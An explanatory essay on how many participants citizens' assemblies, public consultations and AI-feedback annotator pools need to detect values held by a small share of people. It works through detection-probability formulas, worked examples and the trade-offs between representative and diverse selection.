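# Sample size and participant selection for detecting rare but important values

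## How a rare value gets lost in a collective process

Governments, companies and researchers regularly ask a limited number of people what matters to them and treat the answers as a guide to a whole population. For example, a city might convene a citizens' assembly, a ministry might invite public comment on a draft rule, or an AI company might pay people to rate a chatbot's answers. Any of these processes can miss something that only a few people consider important. The omission is hard to notice afterwards because a value that nobody mentioned is absent from the record, just as it would be if nobody held it.

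Here, a *value* is something a person thinks matters when deciding how they or others, including AI systems, should act. An *experiential value* is one a person gained through an experience most people haven't had. For example, someone who served a long prison sentence may believe that no institution should make a decision about a person without showing them their file. Someone with a chronic illness may believe that helpers should not press hope on a patient who hasn't asked for it. A refugee may believe that no system should store the names of relatives who stayed behind, however harmless the purpose looks. The *prevalence* of a value is the share of a population that holds it. Its *disclosure rate* is the share of those holders who would express it if they took part in the process.

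Citizens' assemblies make a convenient first case because their steps are easy to see. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines an assembly as a broadly representative group, chosen by lottery, whose members spend significant time learning about an issue and looking for common ground. Choosing people by lot is called *sortition*. According to the OECD, the lottery usually has two stages. Organisers first invite a large number of people picked at random, and those who agree to take part form the *pool*. Organisers then draw the *panel* that meets from this pool, usually within limits that keep the panel similar to the population.

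### One value and 10,000 invitations

Suppose 1% of adults hold a value. Organisers invite 10,000 adults at random, and 100 of them hold it. Overall, 4% accept. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives 2 to 5% as typical. Only 2% of the value's holders accept, perhaps because they are ill, short of time or wary of official letters. The pool of 400 therefore contains two holders, instead of the four it would contain if they accepted at the overall rate. The organisers draw a panel of 100 from the pool at random, with no further limits. A holder who gets a seat speaks up about the value half the time.

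| Step | People | Holders of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an invitation | 10,000 | 100 |
| Accept and enter the pool | 400 | 2 |
| Get a seat on the panel | 100 | 0.5 on average |
| Voice the value | – | 0.25 on average |

Each of the two holders has a chance of 100/400, or 1/4, of getting a seat, and then a chance of 1/2 of speaking. The chance that a given holder both sits on the panel and voices the value is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the chance that this holder stays unheard is 7/8. Both stay unheard with a chance of 7/8 × 7/8, or about 0.77. That leaves 1 − 0.77 = 0.23: the panel has about a 23% chance of hearing the value at all. This figure is the *detection probability*, the chance that at least one participant holds the value and expresses it. (Multiplying treats the two holders' draws as independent. They are not quite, because a seat for one leaves one fewer for the other, but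 the exact answer also rounds to 23%.)

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows roughly how much each one lowers the chance of detection. If holders accepted as readily as everyone else, the pool would contain four of them and the detection probability would be about 41%. If they accepted at 2% but always spoke once seated, it would be about 44%. With both changes, it would be a little over two thirds. The remaining risk of missing the value comes from the size of the panel and the simple random draw.

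Sending more letters does not by itself make detection more likely. With 100,000 invitations, the pool would grow to 4,000 people, including 20 holders of the value, but each would have only a one in 40 chance of a seat, and the detection probability would stay at about 22%. A larger pool helps only if the organisers use it to look for people they would otherwise miss.

### Where the value drops out

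In the example, some people who hold the value are lost at the acceptance, selection and expression stages. In a real process, the value can also be lost in the list from which organisers draw names, the invitation itself, the coding of what people said into categories, and the final summary.

A rare value can first be lost in the list used to recruit participants. If nobody on the list holds the value, the probability of detecting it is zero, whatever happens later. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who compared deliberative processes from 1986 to 2019 for the OECD, warn that the available databases may leave out residents who are not citizens, people without a permanent address and people who have not registered to vote. The refugee in the earlier example may well be missing from an electoral register, and a mailing to households does not reach prisons. The value can also be lost if the people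 on the list who hold it don't respond to the invitation. Response depends on the wording, on who signs the letter and on whether it comes by post, telephone or email, and email alone tends to miss older people.

At Climate Assembly UK, a national panel of 110 people that met in 2020, one point of view almost disappeared from the pool of volunteers. Invitations reached an estimated 60,000 people, and 1,715 volunteered. The organisers asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. Flanigan and colleagues report that people who were "not at all concerned" should have had 6.5 seats in proportion to their share of the population, but only four of them volunteered. Since 6.5 seats in 110 is about 6%, roughly 100 would have volunteered at the average rate of acceptance, so they accepted at about one twenty-fifth of that rate. This is a much larger drop than the halved acceptance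 in the worked example, but indifference to the topic is an unusually direct reason to decline, and holders of a rare value may have no such reason.

Selection from the pool can repair some of this, but only for characteristics the organisers thought to ask about. Most panels have quotas (a minimum and maximum number of seats) for age, gender, place of residence and some measure of income or education, but not for time spent in prison. Quotas on single characteristics also don't protect combinations, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women. In Flanigan and colleagues' simulation based on the UK assembly, a selection method then in use gave some people less than half the chance of a seat that an equal lottery would have given them. People who belonged to several groups with low participation had especially low chances.

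Expression is harder to study, because a transcript does not normally show what people kept to themselves. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg addressed this problem in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* by using recordings of mock juries from Phoenix, Arizona. Participants first wrote down privately how severely a company deserved to be punished, then joined randomly composed groups of six that had to agree unanimously on a penalty. The researchers matched speech to private answers for 956 people. For comparisons between individuals, they used the 767 people in groups where at least 80% of the words could be traced to a known speaker. Participants of colour spoke less than white participants and mentioned their own preference less often, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in what people preferred. It appeared even under a unanimity rule, which ought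 to encourage hearing everyone out. A preferred penalty is not quite a value, and the recordings date from 1999 to 2001, but organisers elsewhere cannot safely assume that every participant will speak, or that people from different social groups are equally likely to disclose their views.

A rare value can be voiced and still get lost when comments are sorted into categories. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and used language models to extract individual claims and assign each one a single main concern, such as economic cost or public health. A claim about the price of a medicine may also express something the writer learned from years of illness, but it gets only one label, which may well be "economic". The published breakdown groups every concern that doesn't exceed 5% in any group of commenters under "Other",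 including religious and moral concerns. "Other" makes up 19.5% of the claims of private individuals and 3.9% of those of law firms. This is a sensible way to keep a table readable, but it makes the table least informative about the people most likely to be writing from personal experience, and a value that 1% of them hold would almost never get its own row.

The last place a rare value can get lost is the summary, which language models increasingly write. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. For each of two questions, 1,000 people in the United States wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. A separate model then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions that their writers thought were unusual scored up to 0.08 lower on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 lower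 on one about how AI changes life. Splitting the opinions at random produced almost no gap, so group size does not explain the result. However, the effect is small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of about 0.48). The test also did not isolate opinions as rare as those held by one person in a hundred.

One respondent in that study described AI as a place to talk about post-traumatic stress without being judged. The respondent felt in a minority, but software that searched for opinions unlike their neighbours did not flag this one, because it resembled many others about AI as a source of support. Experiential values are prone to this error because whoever codes or summarises the response recognises a familiar theme and overlooks the part that only a few people could have written.

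A language model cannot simply fill in what the participants left out. When Spangher and colleagues had models write their own comments on proposed rules, only 0.8% of the claims from GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, were arguments from experience, compared with 5.8% of the claims from people.

### The same losses in the rating of AI answers

Companies that build language models also consult a limited group of people, and the results shape how the models behave toward everyone else. The dominant technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out in four steps:

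1. People called annotators rank alternative answers from a model, for example by how harmful they are.
2. Where several annotators have judged the same answer, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the combined rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which can give a score to any answer.
4. Further training adjusts the original model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

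The people whose ratings make up a dataset are its *annotator pool*, and a rare value can be lost there in most of the ways it can be lost at an assembly. Recruitment can leave out the people who hold the value, just as an assembly's list and invitation can. Annotators can also express less than people in a meeting, because a ranking cannot convey a value unless the available answers differ on it. Combining the ratings then replaces both coding and summary, and can remove the value in a single step. If three people rate each pair of answers and the majority decides, a lone holder whose value leads them to disagree with the other two is always outvoted. The developer may also check annotators against its own reference answers, which can make a holder's ratings look careless.

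### Why rarity does not settle importance

A value held by only 1% of people can matter to many of the other 99%. People hold experiential values because something uncommon happened to them, such as a long illness or a year in a cell. Most other people have never had occasion to consider the value, let alone reject it, and many of them might come to hold it after the same experience. Rules about prisons or asylum also fall mainly on people who have had, or will have, the experience in question. And if the value comes up in a panel of 100, the one member who holds it can persuade the other 99.

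Rarity is not evidence that a value is good. Some values are rare because most people have considered them and found them mistaken or cruel. It is also right for a group choosing between things its members want to consider how many people want each one. How common a value is can help decide how much weight it gets once people know about it, but it is a poor reason for not finding out what the value is.

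### Hearing, counting and giving influence

How much a 23% chance should worry the organisers depends on what they want from their participants. They might have any of three quite different aims, and people often call a sample that serves any one of them "representative". *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how that word came to mean a proportional match with the population, broad coverage of what the population contains, inclusion, and a claim to authority.

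*Detection* means hearing a value at least once, so one person who holds it and can explain it well may be enough. Organisers can recruit wherever such people are likely to be, through patient groups or charities that work with former prisoners. For detection, the participants do not need to be representative of the population.

*Estimation* means learning how many people hold the value. It requires a much larger sample than detection does, and every member of the population must have a known, non-zero chance of selection so that analysts can weight the answers correctly. Suppose one person in a random sample of 100 holds the value, and everyone answers candidly. The value has been detected, but the result is nearly worthless as an estimate because the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

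*Influence* means that the holders' view can change the outcome. It depends on how many of them have seats, the decision rule and whether the others respond to what they say. In the mock juries, when members disagreed with their group, the discussion took up the preferences of white members more than those of members of colour. Elder and colleagues report that a second participant of colour in a group of six did not narrow the gap in speaking, but too few groups had three or more to show the effect of larger numbers.

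Efforts to improve estimates can reduce participation, as happened in American agriculture. In the nineteenth century, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer crop reporters, farmers with a reputation for good judgment who reported on their neighbours' fields as well as their own. Their reports proved inaccurate, and the department eventually switched to probability sampling, in which chance decides who is asked. This addressed the estimation problem but ended the long relationships through which the volunteers had taken part. Chasalow and Levy conclude that being in a representative sample does not guarantee people any power over how others use the data.

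The aims can also conflict within a single panel. Suppose the organisers of the assembly with 10,000 invitations reserve 20 of the 100 seats for people who hold the 1% value. With a disclosure rate of one half, someone will almost certainly voice it. But anyone who estimates the value's prevalence from the share of panel members who hold it will overestimate it twentyfold, and in a vote, 1% of the population will have 20% of the votes.

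## Deciding whether the process should find values or speak for the public

Reserving 20 of 100 seats for people who hold a value shared by only 1% of the public makes sense if the panel's job is to discover what those people care about, but it is much harder to defend if the panel will decide something on everyone's behalf. Organisers therefore need to settle what the process is for before they decide how many people to invite or how to choose them.

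Two North American consultations had different purposes. In 2007, organisers in Vermont wanted to know which sources of electricity residents would favour if they had time to study the options. They telephoned people at random and invited 750 to a two-day meeting, and 152 agreed to come. Participants answered survey questions before and after the discussion, and the organisers presented the later answers as what Vermonters in general would think. That claim depends on the participants resembling the state's population. A few years earlier, researchers in British Columbia had held eleven focus groups on genomics. They worried that experts' attention to safety would crowd out other concerns, such as who would profit. They recruited some participants through random calls and others, including campaigners, scientists and regulators, through contacts and referrals. Because the researchers wanted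 to find the range of hopes and concerns, the groups did not need to match the province's population.

### What the raters of AI answers are for

Companies that collect ratings of AI answers face the same choice, though they rarely say so. Coyne distinguishes three reasons a developer might let an annotator's judgment count, and each implies a different annotator pool.

Under the *extension* model, annotators stand in for the designers, who cannot judge every answer themselves. A good annotator makes the judgment the designers would have made, and the designers can overrule anyone who doesn't. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring annotators, they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff.

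Under the *evidence* model, annotators know something the designers don't, so their disagreement gives the designers a reason to reconsider. The right pool depends on what the developer wants to learn. To learn whether an answer would harm someone, a developer needs people in a position to know, often those exposed to the harm. To learn what a community finds offensive, it needs a representative sample of that community or people who are unusually good at predicting its reactions.

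Under the *authority* model, the annotators' judgments count because of who the annotators are. A single annotator has no such authority, but Coyne suggests that a group can gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to the group's authority. The group then works like a small legislature.

| Model | Who belongs in the pool | What a value held by 1% amounts to |
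|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | An error, unless the designers share it |
| Evidence about facts, such as harms | People in a position to know | A possible reason to change the answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | People who mirror the community or read it well | The view of about 1% |
| Authority | A random, representative group | About 1% of the votes |

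Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined. A developer that picks annotators for agreeing with it cannot then say that the public decided. Assembly organisers make a similar mistake if they fill a panel with people who have an uncommon experience and then present its vote as the will of the public, because a panel recruited that way has no authority to speak for the public.

Coyne recommends separate rating processes for separate kinds of question, and the search for rare values involves two kinds. Whether anyone holds a value, and why, is a matter of evidence, but reasonable people will often keep disputing whether that value should govern how an AI system treats everyone. Coyne thinks only extension or authority is appropriate for disputes that no independent standard can settle.

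### Representative groups and diverse groups

Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, finds two meanings of "representative" in the work of Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who promoted sampling around 1900. A sample can be representative because a fair procedure produced it, or because its composition matches the population. A fair lottery can still produce a lopsided panel by chance.

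A *diverse* group contains a wide range of the differences that matter, in whatever proportions. Suppose two common outlooks account for 90% of a population and ten rarer ones for 1% each. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, report that the median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members. A perfectly proportional panel of that size would give 36 seats to the two common outlooks and four to all the others, so at least six of the ten rare outlooks would be absent. A diverse panel could give each rare outlook two seats and leave 20 for the common ones. It would include many more outlooks, but its composition would no longer show how common each one was.

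Organisers who want a diverse group still have to choose which differences to look for, because there are always more differences than seats. Counting perspectives is a poor way to choose. In a consultation about prisons, a fifth kind of legal professional would probably add less than the first former prisoner.

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, suggest representing discourses (roughly, shared ways of understanding an issue) as well as people, perhaps in a formal Chamber of Discourses. A minority outlook could then have a seat even if few people held it. But someone must identify a discourse before giving it a seat, so the chamber would work better for outlooks people already recognise than for values nobody has yet heard.

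### The case for equal chances

The usual argument for sortition starts from equality. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) takes two of sortition's main advantages, representation and fairness, from the sociologist Fredrik Engelstad's 1989 account, and interprets fairness as an equal chance of selection for every member of the population. Engelstad also argues that a lottery ignores the money and speaking skill that help people win elections, and that people have no reason to blame themselves if they aren't chosen or to feel superior if they are. According to Flanigan and colleagues, an equal chance of selection assures each person an equal say in the decision.

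*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) cites a 1999 book by Lyn Carson and Brian Martin for the principle of near-equal chances. Carson and Martin also stress that nobody can control a lottery and that everyone can see this. Their point is a serious difficulty for any search for rare values, because organisers who can choose people with "important" experiences can also choose people who agree with them.

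Giving every member of the public an equal chance of a seat can require giving some volunteers a better chance than others. In the earlier example, holders of the value accepted invitations half as often as everyone else, so an invited holder had about a 0.5% chance of reaching the panel, against 1% for invited people overall. To equalise these chances, the organisers would have to double the chance of a seat for holders who volunteered, from one in four to one in two. This is why selection algorithms aim for chances as equal as the quotas allow. Similarly, if an official list leaves out half of a group, doubling the selection rate for those who remain on it restores the group's proper share. Such corrections serve political equality, and the objection to oversampling (selecting members of a group at a higher rate than their share of the population) applies only when organisers go beyond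 them.

To estimate something about a population, researchers need to know each person's chance of being selected, but those chances don't have to be equal. Early statisticians still treated an equal chance as a defining feature of a good sample, and Chasalow and Levy suggest this may have been because it seemed fair. The remaining argument for equal chances is moral, and it is strongest when participants have power over a decision.

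Public attitudes to selection methods seem to vary with what is at stake. When Erez (1985) asked hundreds of US prisoners how to choose inmates for a beneficial course, they strongly preferred selection by need and liked random selection least. However, Spada and Peixoto cite experimental evidence that citizens see an assembly as noticeably less legitimate if it becomes even slightly less representative. A place on a course gives nobody power over others, which may explain some of the difference.

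### The case for seeking out people who are missing

The argument for unequal selection is based on what people know. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *epistemic injustice* for wronging someone as a knower. One form is disbelieving people out of prejudice. Another is leaving them without shared concepts for what happened to them, as happened to victims of sexual harassment before it had a name. Coyne applies the idea to annotation, arguing that a group may suffer this injustice if developers exclude it from judgments about what is harmful. On this view, leaving former prisoners out of a consultation on prisons can wrong them even if the other participants reach the right conclusion.

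There is also a practical argument from standpoint theory, which holds that people outside a situation often cannot anticipate how a decision will harm those inside it. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) makes a related argument about legislatures, that having members of a group present matters far more for discussion than for counting votes. Their experience adds most where groups mistrust each other, or where a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning its members have not yet worked out what they want. Many values that no consultation has asked about are probably uncrystallized too.

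People in this position may need to talk to one another first. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge describes "enclave" discussion, in which people who share an experience clarify their ideas together before presenting them to indifferent or hostile audiences. Mansbridge's example is the Black Maternal Health Caucus in the US Congress. A search for values can do the same by bringing several former prisoners together, whereas a lottery for a panel of 100 might select only one, who would have to put the experience into words alone.

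People with relevant experience can still be wrong. Two people can leave the same prison with opposite views about how prisons should treat inmates, and a charity asked to suggest participants may send its most practised speakers. The argument supports hearing from several people with the experience and taking their reasons seriously, but not assuming that they are right.

### More than an equal say

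The 20 reserved seats would give holders of the value about 25 times as many seats per person as anyone else. If the panel votes, they would have more than an equal say. People with other uncommon experiences could object that they have no reserved seats, and there are too many such experiences to reserve seats for them all. Weighting can correct a percentage afterwards, but it cannot undo the effect of having 20 people rather than one argue for a position over several weekends.

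However, equal chances of selection give people very unequal chances of having their values heard. In the earlier example, the panel had only a 41% chance of hearing the 1% value, even if its holders accepted invitations as readily as everyone else. A value held by 30% of people would almost certainly come up if its holders were just as likely to voice it. If one holder of a common value isn't selected, someone else will raise it, but a rare value may depend on a single person being selected.

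This is a good reason to oversample when the aim is to find values, but a much weaker reason to give the extra participants votes. Reserving seats on a deciding panel both adds these participants and gives them votes.

### Splitting the work between two groups

Organisers can use one sample, with unequal chances of selection, to find values and a separate, representative panel to judge them. Courts do something similar. They call witnesses for what they know, and people generally accept that a bystander to a robbery is more likely to testify than other citizens. Jurors decide the case, and courts choose them by lot.

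There are two partial precedents, though neither tests whether a representative panel will take up a rare value found by an oversampled group. *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) proposes dividing lawmaking among several bodies chosen by lot. In the version that newDemocracy summarises, an Agenda Council drawn from interested people, rather than the public at large, decides which topics need new laws. In British Columbia, the focus group results helped the researchers choose human tissue banks and genetically modified salmon as topics for later public deliberations.

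Spada and Peixoto give a reason for finding values before making a decision. They imagine a panel choosing between options A and B. A sampling problem has excluded people whose arguments would have persuaded everyone to choose B, so the panel overwhelmingly supports A. Requiring a large majority does not help, because A would easily pass. They recommend that organisers stop claiming to represent the whole population and concentrate on specific failures of inclusion, such as the absence of renters from planning meetings. A group that finds values could address these failures and leave the decision to a panel with a better claim to speak for the public.

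The two tasks are not fully separate, because whoever decides what the panel discusses has power over the result. If the first group produces 40 values and the panel has 20 hours, each value gets half an hour, and common concerns get less time than they otherwise would. If staff shorten the list, they gain that power instead. Organisers can limit the problem by publishing the full list and letting the panel add to it. They should also leave out how many people in the first group held each value, since the panel could mistake that number for a measure of public support.

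A written list also leaves the judging panel with no one to explain the values on it. Mansbridge's argument about discussion applies here too, because panel members who read that some patients don't want others to press hope on them can't ask those patients what they mean. People who hold the value could attend as witnesses without a vote. This would preserve equality in the decision, but the mock juries described earlier suggest that being in the room does not guarantee equal attention.

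### If the panel votes the value down

A representative panel of 100 will contain, on average, one person who holds a value shared by 1% of the public. The other 99 may reject the value after understanding it well, or they may reject it because they have never needed it. In the latter case, the second stage repeats the epistemic injustice that the first group was meant to remedy. Organisers can't tell from the vote alone which happened, but they can ask a witness beforehand whether the panel has described the value correctly, and ask the panel afterwards for its reasons.

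A minority can lose something important even when the vote is fair. Coyne notes that losers have more reason to accept majority rule when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. Former prisoners may win votes about parks or taxes, but they are likely to be outnumbered every time on how prisons treat people. Supermajority rules offer them little protection. Spada and Peixoto found several practical guides recommending that about 80% of a panel should support a recommendation. On a panel of 100, 21 members could then block a new rule that violates a value former prisoners hold, but passing a rule that protects it would take 80. Where current practice already ignores that value, the threshold helps keep the practice in place.

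The value can still be recorded. The OECD, in a passage that Spada and Peixoto quote, says that some assemblies publish a minority report with proposals that won some support but not enough. A later panel or legislature can return to these proposals. AI training has no automatic equivalent, so a developer that combines ratings by majority would have to keep the dissenting ratings and use them separately.

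Some questions don't need one answer for everyone. An AI system can avoid urging a patient to be hopeful if the patient has asked it not to, and still encourage others. But an institution must either adopt or reject a rule that it show prisoners their files. In both cases, the panel should vote on what to do given that some people hold the value. A vote on whether members agree with the value would miss those who don't share it but might be willing to accommodate it.

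## Calculating how many participants are needed

The number of participants needed in a separate group set up to find values depends on the prevalence of the value, its disclosure rate and how sure the organisers want to be of hearing it. The size of the population hardly matters unless the population is small.

### The detection formula

Let p stand for a value's prevalence and d for its disclosure rate. A participant picked at random has a chance of p × d, or pd, of both holding and expressing the value, and a chance of 1 − pd of adding nothing about it. If n participants are independent of one another, the chance that none of them mentions the value is 1 − pd multiplied by itself n times. The detection probability is what remains:

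detection probability = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

For example, if 1% of people hold a value and half of them would express it, pd is 0.005. The chance that none of 100 participants expresses the value is 0.995^100, or about 0.61, so the detection probability is about 39%.

Organisers usually need to work the other way, from a target probability T to a number of participants. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − pd)

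which they then round up. For a 95% chance of hearing a 1% value that every holder would express, the calculation is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so they need 299 people.

| Prevalence | All holders would express it | Half would | A quarter would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 119 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 11,982 |

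*Participants needed for a 95% detection probability*

The number of participants needed depends only on the product of prevalence (p) and disclosure rate (d), so halving either has the same effect. At 1% prevalence, the number is 299 if all holders disclose the value and 598 if only half do. If organisers can get all holders to speak up instead of half, that helps as much as recruiting 299 more people and probably costs much less. Dividing 3 by pd approximates every number in the table, giving 300 and 600 for these two cases.

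A 95% target is a convention, and organisers can choose another. For the 1% value with full disclosure, 161 people give an 80% chance and 459 give a 99% chance. Each additional 230 or so participants cuts the chance of missing the value by 90%. If 4% of the people invited take part, recruiting 299 participants requires about 7,500 invitation letters.

Researchers in other fields use the same calculation. *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (2015) uses it to work out how many participants are needed to find problems in a planned study, such as a question that people misread, and also arrives at 59 for a problem that affects 5% of participants. The *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, which gives European advice on foot and mouth disease, applies it to animals. The chance that testing one animal reveals the disease is the chance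 that the animal is infected multiplied by the chance that the test detects the infection, just as pd is the chance that a participant holds a value multiplied by the chance that they express it.

Ecologists have to allow for animals that are present but that nobody sees. Delgado (2022), in *Detecting target species*, calculates how many plots of land a team must search to find a rare species. With an average of one animal per thousand plots, a 95% chance requires 2,996 plots, and if searchers overlook half the animals, it requires 5,992. (The first figure is one higher than in the table above because a plot can contain more than one animal, which calls for a slightly different formula.)

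### What panels of ordinary size can hear

If 1% of people hold a value, a random panel of 100 contains one holder on average but has only a 63% chance of containing any. The chance is 37% for no holders, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. The average is still one because some panels contain several holders.

Most panels are smaller than that. *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (Spada and Peixoto, 2023) puts most of them at around 70 members or fewer. When the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed such panels more than three decades ago, he suggested 1,000 members.

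| Panel size | Chance of hearing a 1% value | Lowest prevalence that gives a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 22% |
| 43 | 35% | 6.7% |
| 70 | 51% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 340 | 97% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

*Random selection, with every holder on the panel expressing the value*

The panels of 43 and 340 come from *Sample Size for Mini-Publics* (Carson, 2017), which explains how the newDemocracy Foundation chooses the size of its citizens' juries in Australia. Early juries in the United States had 12 to 15 members, and decision-makers complained that this was too few. The foundation calculates jury sizes the way pollsters calculate sample sizes, because people are familiar with opinion polls, but it doesn't claim that its juries are statistically representative. If 80% of a jury supports a recommendation and the margin of error is 15 percentage points, at least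 65% of the public would probably come to a similar view after the same discussion. At the usual 95% confidence level, that margin requires 43 people. For a 2016 jury on the nuclear fuel cycle in South Australia, the foundation wanted 99% confidence and a margin of 7 points, which requires 340 people.

This is a sensible way to choose the size of a panel that votes, where the question is whether a large majority on the panel would still be a majority among the public. It is a poor guide to whether the panel will hear a rare value. A jury of 43 will more likely than not miss a value held by 1% of the public, even if every juror speaks openly.

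Spada also counts combinations of characteristics. If a population divides into five equal groups by each of ethnicity, age, income and region, and into two by gender, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel with one member from each needs 1,250 seats. But 1,250 seats are enough only if organisers fill them one combination at a time. A random draw of 1,250 people would leave out about 37% of the combinations, for the same reason that a random panel of 100 so often leaves out a 1% value. A random panel would need roughly 12,600 people for a 95% chance of including every combination.

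### Hearing a value twice, or hearing many values

One mention may not be enough. A single participant might express a value badly, or a note-taker might misunderstand it, and a second holder gives the organisers something to compare. To hear a value at least twice, they have to rule out both no mentions and exactly one. The chance of exactly one mention is n × pd × (1 − pd)^(n − 1), because any of the n participants could be the one who speaks. The detection probability for two mentions is therefore

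1 − (1 − pd)^n − n × pd × (1 − pd)^(n − 1)

If 1% of people hold a value and all of them would mention it, a study needs 473 participants for a 95% chance of hearing it at least twice. That is 174 more than the 299 needed to hear it at least once, so the second mention requires far fewer additional participants than the first. Fugard and Potts (2015) used the same idea to build a planning tool for interview studies, which they describe in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*.

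Organisers are also rarely looking for just one value. Suppose a population has 50 values of 1% prevalence, and holding one of them makes a person neither more nor less likely to hold another. A group of 299 has a 95% chance of hearing any particular one, but only about an 8% chance of hearing all 50. On average, it misses two or three. The chance of hearing all of them is

(1 − (1 − pd)^n)^50

which reaches 95% at about 685 participants. This is a little over twice the number for a single value, and further values add surprisingly little: 100 of them would require about 754 people. The reason is that each extra participant reduces the chance of missing every value on the list at once.

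In practice, values often overlap. Someone who spent years in prison may have views about both personal files and solitary confinement. This overlap makes almost no difference to the number of participants needed. However the values overlap, the chance of missing at least one is at most the sum of the chances of missing each. With 688 participants, that sum is below 5%.

### When the people who take part are different

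The formula assumes that a value is as common among participants as in the population, which is often not the case. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) notes that a panel drawn at random from volunteers would tend to be older and more educated than the public.

In theory, the solution is to use the prevalence among the people who would take part. In the earlier example with 10,000 invitations, only 0.5% of the volunteers held the 1% value. If half of those who hold it speak, pd is 0.0025, and the number of participants needed for a 95% chance of detecting the value rises from 598 to 1,197.

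Much larger increases are possible. If people unconcerned about climate change had volunteered for Climate Assembly UK at the average rate, they would have made up about 6% of the pool, and a random group of 50 would have had a 95% chance of including one. They actually made up four in every 1,715, so a random draw from a large pool would need about 1,280 people for the same chance. This correction relies on a national figure for climate concern. If no survey has measured a value, organisers cannot calculate the correction, and the formula's result is too low by an unknown amount.

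### When participants resemble one another

Participants are not independent if they come from the same households, workplaces or support groups. The tenth person from a charity for former prisoners adds less new information than the first. The usual measure of this loss is the *design effect*, the factor by which a sample has to grow to give estimates as precise as those from independent participants. For clusters of m people, it is

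design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between members of the same cluster. If r is 0, they are no more alike than strangers, and the design effect is 1. If r is 1, they are identical, and the design effect is m, so a whole cluster is worth one person. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

The European Social Survey's *Round 11 ESS sampling guidelines* (2023) report that r lies between 0.03 and 0.10 in most of the survey's countries, where the clusters are small geographical areas. In one Irish round, interviewers expected to complete an average of 5.45 interviews per area and r was 0.10, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4.45 × 0.10 = 1.445. The guidelines recommend more areas with fewer people in each. In their example with r = 0.06, cutting the interviews per area from 16 to 8 reduces the total number of interviews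 from about 3,480 to 2,599 without losing precision, although interviewers must visit 325 areas instead of 217.

Suppose organisers recruit participants in groups of ten with r = 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so detecting a value held by 1% of people takes 434 participants instead of 299. This figure is cautious because the design effect describes how grouping affects the precision of an estimated percentage, whereas detection requires only one participant who holds the value. Under a common model in which prevalence varies between groups and averages 1%, 370 people in 37 groups would be enough. However, the survey's correlations are averages over many ordinary questions. A value that refugees hold may be much more concentrated, since refugees from one country often settle in the same few districts.

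Collecting many answers from each person is the extreme case. If 40 annotators each rate 250 pairs of AI answers, the dataset contains 10,000 ratings. An annotator who doesn't hold a value won't hold it in any of their 250 ratings, so for finding values, r is 1, the design effect is 250 and the effective sample size is 40. However many ratings they produce, a random group of 40 people has a 33% chance of including someone with a value that 1% of the population holds.

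People at the same meeting can also stay silent for the same reason. Suppose half of all chairs run meetings in a way that keeps everyone who holds a value quiet, while the other half put everyone at ease, so that all holders disclose it. The average disclosure rate is 50%, and the formula gives a 95% chance of hearing a value held by 1% of people at one meeting of 598. The real chance is just under 50%, because under the wrong chair no one discloses the value, however many people attend. Ten meetings of 60 people, each with a different chair, would have about a 92% chance.

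### When nobody knows the prevalence

Because the prevalence of a value that no one has yet heard is unknown, organisers can treat p as a threshold, the lowest prevalence they are unwilling to miss. The foot and mouth guidance does this when it sets a "design prevalence" for the infection. With 299 participants and full disclosure, organisers can say that any given value held by at least 1% of the people willing to take part had at least a 95% chance of coming up. This applies even to values they would never have thought to ask about.

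Using a best guess for p instead is risky. Suppose a value's prevalence is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, an average of 1%. In a group of 299, the detection probability is about 45% in the first case and over 99% in the second, so the overall chance is 72%, well short of the 95% expected at a prevalence of 1%. Because that 95% is already close to certain, a lower prevalence than expected reduces the chance of detection much more than a higher one increases it.

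Organisers need fewer interviews if the population is smaller than the calculation assumes, because each interview with someone who doesn't hold the value raises the share of holders among the people left. If three of an organisation's 300 employees hold a value, 189 random interviews give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with 299 in a large population. Delgado finds a similar reduction for small areas of land. In a city of 100,000, the reduction is about one person.

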